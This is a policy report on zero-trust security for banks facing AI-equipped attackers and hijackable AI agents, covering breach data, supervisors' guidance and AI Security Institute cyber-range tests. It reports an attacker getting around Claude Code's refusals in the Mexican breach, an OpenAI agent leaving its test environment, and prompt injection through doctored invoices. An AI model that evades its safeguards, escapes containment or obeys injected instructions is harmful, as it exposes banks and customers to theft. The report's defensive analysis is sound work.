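This theft shows how much damage one unnecessary permission can do once an attacker gets past the perimeter. It doesn't prove that a bank needs zero trust, because a correctly configured firewall would also have stopped it. A bank's AI agent with the same access would be at least as exposed, because an attacker might be able to exploit it with only a line of text in a document, without needing a misconfigured firewall.

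### How attackers got in during 2025

Capital One's thief exploited a mistake at the network's border and then used valid credentials. Verizon's figures suggest that many attackers still combine the two. In 31% of breaches, attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability, usually a software flaw that the victim hadn't patched. In 13%, they got in with stolen or misused credentials. These shares exclude breaches caused by employees' errors or misuse of their access. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this was the first time in the report's 19-year history that credentials did not rank first.

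Zero trust puts much effort into checking identity, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in a server may not have to log in. Identity checks still matter in many breaches, though often only after the attacker is inside. The 13% counts only the first step of each breach, and according to Passwork, a vendor of password software, Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026) adds that part of the fall to 13% reflects a change of method.

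The figures for finance are less dramatic. Of 1,300 confirmed breaches at financial and insurance firms, 22% began with an exploited vulnerability, 20% with phishing and 15% with credential abuse. Each share has a margin of error of about two percentage points at that sample size, so vulnerabilities and phishing are roughly tied. Phishing and credential abuse together account for 35%, so a bank that moved money from identity to patching based only on the headline might leave itself more exposed.

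*When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, cites the 31% in its discussion of frontier AI. The newest models can't have caused that rise, because Verizon's data end in November 2025 at the latest, about five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws. Slow patching is a more likely cause. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

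The workload has grown since then. Aldasoro and colleagues counted almost 20 newly published critical vulnerabilities a day in the weeks after 1 April 2026, up from about 10 a day from 2022 to 2025. They caution that the count also depends on the size of the software industry and on how many people are looking for flaws.

The speed of intruders is the best argument for zero trust in these data. Crisanto and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first machine they entered to others. A bank that needs 43 days to patch a flaw will sometimes have an intruder. Its limits on lateral movement have to be in place beforehand, because nobody can redesign a network's permissions in 29 minutes.

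Zero trust gives a bank less protection against breaches involving its suppliers. Breaches involving a third party rose to 48% of all the breaches Verizon counted, and to 34% of those in finance. A bank can restrict what a supplier's account may do on the bank's systems, but its gateway can't protect a copy of customer data that the supplier holds.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data. Crisanto and colleagues, whose account draws on an investigation by the security company Gambit, attribute the campaign to a single attacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that a small group was responsible. The data covered up to 195 million identities. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants,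 so the number presumably includes duplicates, businesses or people who have died.

The attacker relied heavily on two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to find weaknesses faster and sort data from hundreds of servers, work that would normally take a team of analysts. Gambit estimates that Claude Code carried out about 75% of the remote hacking activity. The attacker found ways around its occasional refusals and requests for evidence of permission. A person directed the campaign throughout and broke into several of the agencies by hand.

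Despite the use of AI, the weaknesses were mostly familiar. The investigators judged that many of them "could have been addressed through standard security controls". Crisanto and colleagues list patching, changing credentials regularly, dividing the network into segments, and software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack.

This gives some support to zero trust, which includes segmentation and short-lived credentials. But organisations used both long before the term existed, and patching is routine maintenance. The judgement is also an expert opinion formed after the event. Nobody reran the attack against a segmented network, and an attacker who was blocked might have tried another route. The case supports doing basic security work properly more than it supports any particular architecture, and most financial authorities have also emphasised the basics in their response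 to frontier AI.

### Simulated networks

GPT-4.1 was already an old model by the time of the Mexican breach. Newer models are much better at cyberattacks, and the best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests them on cyber ranges. These are simulated networks with computers, services and weaknesses, in which a model has to complete a whole attack by itself. A range typically starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, so it largely tests the lateral movement that zero trust is supposed to limit.

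One early range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step theft from a company's internal database that would take a human expert about 14 to 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an attack on a power plant. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results for a harder range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't plant a route for the model to find.

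| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5-Cyber | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Even that lower rate would matter little to an attacker who could retry for $50.

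No security team was watching the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The earlier ranges also lacked active defenders, and the models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute therefore said in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy had stronger controls, so it partly answers that question. But a noisy attack that succeeds after five hours on an unmonitored network might fail in ten minutes at a bank with security staff on duty. Capital One's experience suggests that it might also succeed before anyone looked at the alert.

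OpenAI's models also ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, so a criminal using the public version would find the attack harder. But safeguards offer only limited protection, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them, and the developer can't recall the model. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new ranges, though neither completed the institute's hardest range.

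These tests show that a bank should expect more intruders who can navigate a network without help. They don't show how much zero trust would slow them down, because the published results don't compare the same network with and without it. The institute could test this fairly easily by building one range with broad trust between machines and another with a separate check on every resource, then giving the same model the same budget on both. Adding a team of defenders to half the runs would show whether the controls give them enough time to react.

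### Flaws in the enforcing components

A policy enforcement point is itself software, with its own flaws and permissions. At Capital One, the component meant to block outsiders also supplied the account that an intruder used to read the data. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models. The boundary around an AI agent can also fail, so a bank has to consider what would happen if it did.

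Keeping payment credentials in the gateway that checks agents' tool calls puts them out of the agents' reach, but also collects them in one place. For example, if one gateway serves 20 agents, each with a daily payment limit of €20,000, an attacker who takes over the gateway can steal at most €400,000 a day, provided the payment system also enforces those limits. If only the gateway enforces them, the attacker can switch them off, and the loss could be as large as the balance of the accounts.

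A bank should therefore repeat the most important checks inside the payment system, as in the design by Gong and colleagues. It should give each gateway an account that can reach only the systems its agents use, and store the gateway's logs where the gateway can't alter them. It should also patch gateways before most of the systems behind them.

Testers can check these precautions by starting with control of the gateway and trying to send one payment to an account the bank has never paid. If the payment goes through, the bank has made the gateway a new perimeter and trusts whatever is inside it.

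## What supervisors have found and now expect

Banks rarely publish their failures, but supervisors can demand their documents and question their staff, so supervisors' reviews are the best public evidence of ordinary practice across many firms. Supervisors usually also use the letters and bulletins that report these findings to tell firms what to do. A supervisor's expectation that banks test their AI agents isn't evidence that any bank does so, or that the tests work.

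### APRA's review of large firms

In late 2025, APRA closely examined a group of firms it had chosen from Australia's largest banks, insurers and pension trustees. All the chosen firms were adopting AI. APRA sent its findings to the whole industry in April 2026.

APRA found that the firms' systems for managing identities and permissions had not yet adjusted to non-human users such as AI agents. Such a bank would struggle to give the invoice agent its own identity, or to revoke the agent's access without also revoking Marta's. APRA doesn't specify what was missing, so the finding could cover both an agent that uses an employee's password and the less serious problem of an agent with its own account that nobody reviews.

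Some employees also used AI tools outside the approved controls. In many cases, firms had no technical restrictions to block this and relied instead on written policy or on detecting it afterwards. The finding concerns employees, but written rules are an even weaker control on AI agents.

The firms' security testing did not fully cover their own AI or attacks by outsiders using AI. Firms relied on point-in-time checks and samples, which APRA considers ill suited to models that adapt and degrade. Few had continuous validation or monitoring that would reveal a failing control promptly. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to examine AI, especially agents, and boards relied too heavily on suppliers' presentations. A supplier may report no successful attacks without giving the number of attempts, and a board can learn very little from that result unless it asks for the number.

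APRA gives no firm counts or percentages, only words such as "few", "some" and "many", so "few" could mean two firms out of ten or six out of forty. Because APRA picked the firms, the results can't represent the whole industry. Smaller firms may have weaker controls, but they may also have fewer agents to control. The review is also a year old. It is fairly good evidence that large firms lacked important parts of both safeguards, but it can't show how much harm resulted because it doesn't compare losses at firms with good and bad controls.

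APRA's findings on suppliers affect testing too. Some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI, and few had tested a plan for replacing a critical one. Contracts often lacked specific terms on audit rights or changes to the model. Crisanto and colleagues describe how access can disappear suddenly. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive led Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until 1 July. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only three days, so few banks can have depended on it. But a bank that had to switch its invoice agent to another model that weekend would have needed to have already tested the replacement against attacks.

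### The UK review and survey

In September 2026, the FCA published a review of how several firms were using and testing frontier models to find weaknesses in their own systems, and how they were preparing for attackers who do the same. Its subject is different from this report's.

Firms told the FCA that the models find flaws faster than staff can repair them. Experts discount many of the findings, but the genuine ones still strain the teams that write and test patches. The models can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so a bank that repairs only the flaws rated most severe may remain exposed. Limits on movement between systems could stop such an attack even if some of the flaws remain.

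The work also exposed weaknesses in firms' access controls. This agrees with APRA's finding, though the FCA was summarising what firms reported about themselves, and neither regulator gives a number of firms. The review contains no results from attacks on banks' own customer or payment agents.

In the Bank of England and FCA survey of October 2026, 94% of the firms that answered the full questionnaire had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, according to DIGIT. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and leakage testing, which checks whether a system gives away confidential data. At least four firms in ten therefore had a policy but reported no ongoing monitoring. The published figures don't show how the answers overlap, so the share that reported all three practices could be anywhere from zero to about half.

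About half is well above APRA's "few", but the two findings may not measure the same thing. A firm that checks a dashboard once a month could report ongoing monitoring, whereas APRA was looking for continuous checks that would detect drift, bias and broken controls. Firms also tend to rate their own controls more generously than an examiner would. The survey asked about AI in general, so even a firm that monitors its credit models may never have tested its AI agents with simulated attacks.

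Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems in the survey, but 53% of those that firms rated highly material. Banks therefore often have the least control over the inner workings of the systems that matter most to them, which makes the permissions they set and the tests they run more important.

### What Canada's supervisor suggests

The most specific advice for banks comes from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), a supervisor that has issued two bulletins. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in April, deals mainly with attacks by outsiders using AI. It explicitly names zero trust, which it describes as an approach that verifies every access request. It also suggests red teaming with AI-enabled attack techniques, and zero-trust segmentation when a bank knows about a flaw but can't patch it yet.

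OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from July, covers the AI that institutions run themselves. It never uses the term zero trust, but most of the controls are there:

- a unique non-human identity for each agent
- least privilege, with permissions limited in scope
- access granted only when needed, through short-lived credentials
- lists of approved tools, and gateways in front of them
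- human approval for high-impact actions
- logs of what agents do, and periodic reviews of their access

The July bulletin also suggests adding prompt injection to adversarial testing, without fixing how often to test.

A bank could adopt nearly everything on OSFI's list and still pay the thief in Marta's case. Human approval would help only if the bank counted a €4,200 payment as high-impact, and the list omits the payee rule that stops the theft. Advice written for every institution has this limit because a supervisor can't write each agent's rules. An examiner who only ticked off the list would therefore miss the gap, but would find it by asking for a demonstration that the bank's controls stop a doctored invoice.

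OSFI also suggests restricting an AI system's inputs to trusted and approved data sources. A bank can't fully do this for an agent that handles suppliers' invoices, because even if it approves the mailbox, strangers still write much of what arrives there.

### The UK, the US and other authorities

The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury judged in a joint statement of May 2026 that frontier models can already achieve more in cyberattacks than a skilled practitioner could. They want firms to find and repair flaws faster, and to use access management and network security to limit what an attacker's model can reach. The statement does not cover banks' own AI agents and, according to a footnote, is not meant to introduce new expectations.

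Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, advises clients not to dismiss the statement for that reason. It expects supervisors to judge existing systems and controls against the greater threat. A bank's patching schedule could therefore become inadequate even if the rules don't change. The firm also recommends that banks record why they did or didn't adopt automated defences, which would be useful evidence after a breach.

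UK authorities have since published more on firms' own use of AI. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), a summary of industry discussions rather than guidance, covers the tools and controls that surround a model used for cyber defence. It notes that the model's own guardrails may be only one part of the design, alongside user permissions, isolated networks and approval steps. These controls matter for continuous testing because an AI system that can find a way into the bank is dangerous to leave unprotected.

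In October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from supervisory work. In late November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agentic products in finance. The UK regulators also issued effective practices on AI and cyber risk that month, which Financial News describes as non-binding.

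US regulators have issued less guidance on AI agents. In April, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from models that are wrong or misused. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) introduces the new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, the OCC explains, they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

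The exclusion matters less than it might seem, because the guidance creates no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, cites the footnote's next sentence, where the agencies say that banks' own risk management should guide the controls on anything left out. The US Treasury also offers a voluntary framework for AI risk. Agents remain subject to general supervision. The OCC fined Capital One over ordinary failures of risk management, and it could similarly pursue a bank whose agent leaked customers' data.

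OSFI refers institutions to its model-risk guideline for AI, while the US agencies exclude agents from theirs, so a bank that runs the same agent in Toronto and New York gets different advice.

The main binding law in the EU is DORA, which imposes the testing duties described earlier. The law firm Linklaters reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Supervisory Authorities recently issued guidance on frontier AI without adding rules. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the ECB asked banks to use existing AI tools to look for even minor vulnerabilities. Germany's supervisor, BaFin, has set up a division for targeted inspections that take far less time than a full review.

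The same paper describes a June circular from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority reminding banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks will come at machine speed and scale. The authority is also developing a framework for testing how well banks respond and recover. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has formed a taskforce with the banks' association to share information and write guidance. As the paper describes them, both efforts mainly concern attackers who use AI, and neither sets binding rules for a bank's own agents.

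| Text | Main concern | Measures most relevant to agents | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRA letter, April 2026 | Firms' own AI and outside attackers | Controls on agents, security assessments throughout a system's life, continuous monitoring | Expectations under existing prudential standards, with a threat of enforcement |
| OSFI bulletin, April 2026 | Outside attackers | A check on every access request; AI-specific red teaming | Mostly measures that institutions "can consider" under existing guidelines |
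| OSFI bulletin, July 2026 | Firms' own AI | Unique identities, narrow permissions, short-lived credentials, tests with prompt injection | Measures that institutions "can consider" under existing guidelines |
| UK joint statement, May 2026 | Outside attackers | Access management and network security | No new expectations, but existing resilience rules bind firms |
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Models other than generative and agentic AI | None | No enforceable standards |
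| DORA | Technology risk of all kinds | Regular tests of systems behind critical functions | Binding EU law |

None of these texts clearly requires a bank to attack its agents after every change. APRA comes closest, calling for security assessments throughout a system's life and criticising point-in-time checks.

### Whether established practice is enough

Crisanto and colleagues, writing in their own names and not for the BIS, conclude that frontier AI does not change the foundations of cyber resilience. They say banks mainly need to apply established practices, including zero-trust architecture, patching and identity management, faster and more intensively. APRA, by contrast, criticises firms that treat AI as "just another technology" and links this to weak monitoring, weak change management and poor control over retiring AI systems.

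Much of this apparent conflict arises because an AI-equipped attacker and a hijacked agent are different threats. Crisanto and colleagues write mostly about attackers, and speed is a large part of the defence against them. A bank that takes 43 days to patch a flaw needs to cut that to a few days, or sometimes hours. For autonomous AI inside firms, they too want "targeted additions" that APRA would be unlikely to oppose, including inventories, activity logs, limits on tools and data, human approval for high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop an agent.

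APRA also applies its existing standards to AI rather than asking for a separate rulebook. It describes its framework as technology-neutral, though it is still considering whether it needs further policy. OSFI's July bulletin suggests that general principles can support specific advice. It ties each group of measures to numbered principles in older guidelines, and its advice is as specific as using short-lived credentials for agents.

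The remaining disagreement is about checking. Suppose an auditor reviews 25 of the invoice agent's payments once a year. Reviewing 25 every month would cover 300 a year, but if none of those invoices contained a hidden instruction, all 300 payments could look perfect and the agent could still be easy to hijack. APRA is right that using the old assurance methods more often would not be enough, because testing for this weakness requires sending the agent doctored invoices.

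Banks have hired people to attack their systems for years, so repeated attacks on agents can fairly be described as an old practice applied to a new target. The dispute is therefore partly about wording, but the wording affects what staff do. A bank that treats its agent as ordinary software will test it when the agent's code changes, but may not test it when the supplier updates the model, even though the new model could be easier to hijack while still completing every invoice correctly.

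At roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026), most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules or guidance. They may be right, since detailed rules about agents would quickly become outdated, but firms also have their own reasons to favour the existing rules, whose broad principles leave them more room to argue that weak controls are good enough. Crisanto and colleagues find agreement among authorities, but this can't settle the question because they compare what authorities have asked for, not what happened at banks afterwards.

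### Small banks

Most authorities adjust their demands to the institution, but they use different measures. The US guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. APRA will judge whether firms control AI risks in proportion to their size, scale and complexity, but it wants monitoring to match how critical each use is. For agents, the use is a much better guide than the size of the bank. A small bank whose agent can release payments needs stronger controls than a large bank whose agent books meeting rooms. Small banks can receive the same fraudulent invoices as large ones, and a €5,000 loss hurts them more.

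Neither APRA nor OSFI estimates what its advice would cost a small bank. Computing is unlikely to be the obstacle, since 3,000 attacks on one agent cost €300 at the ten cents per attempt assumed earlier. The larger cost is staff who can build a realistic copy of the agent, write attacks that fit the business and fix the weaknesses they find. If that work took €60,000 of staff time a year, a bank with twenty similar agents would pay €3,000 per agent, while a bank with one agent would pay the full €60,000 for it.

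Small firms can share some of this cost. *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), published by APRA and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, describes nine roundtables with more than 380 organisations of all sizes. Some larger organisations shared insights and resources with smaller firms, and some arranged practical workshops afterwards. Because these were discussions, they are better evidence of willingness to help than of improved security. Firms that want to exchange commercially sensitive information may need an exemption from Australian competition law.

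Shared attacks would suit small banks that buy the same agent from the same supplier. The supplier could test each new model once, with a large budget, and give every customer the number of attempts and successes. Each bank would still have to test its own permissions and supplier records, because an agent that is safe at one bank might not be safe at another with a much higher payment limit. The banks would also need fresh attacks regularly, since hundreds of firms couldn't keep a common collection secret for long.

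A small bank that can't afford this work can give the agent less power. If the agent only prepares payments to known suppliers and a person releases them, the bank has far fewer harmful actions to test. The agent will save less time, but that may not matter much to a bank with forty invoices a day.
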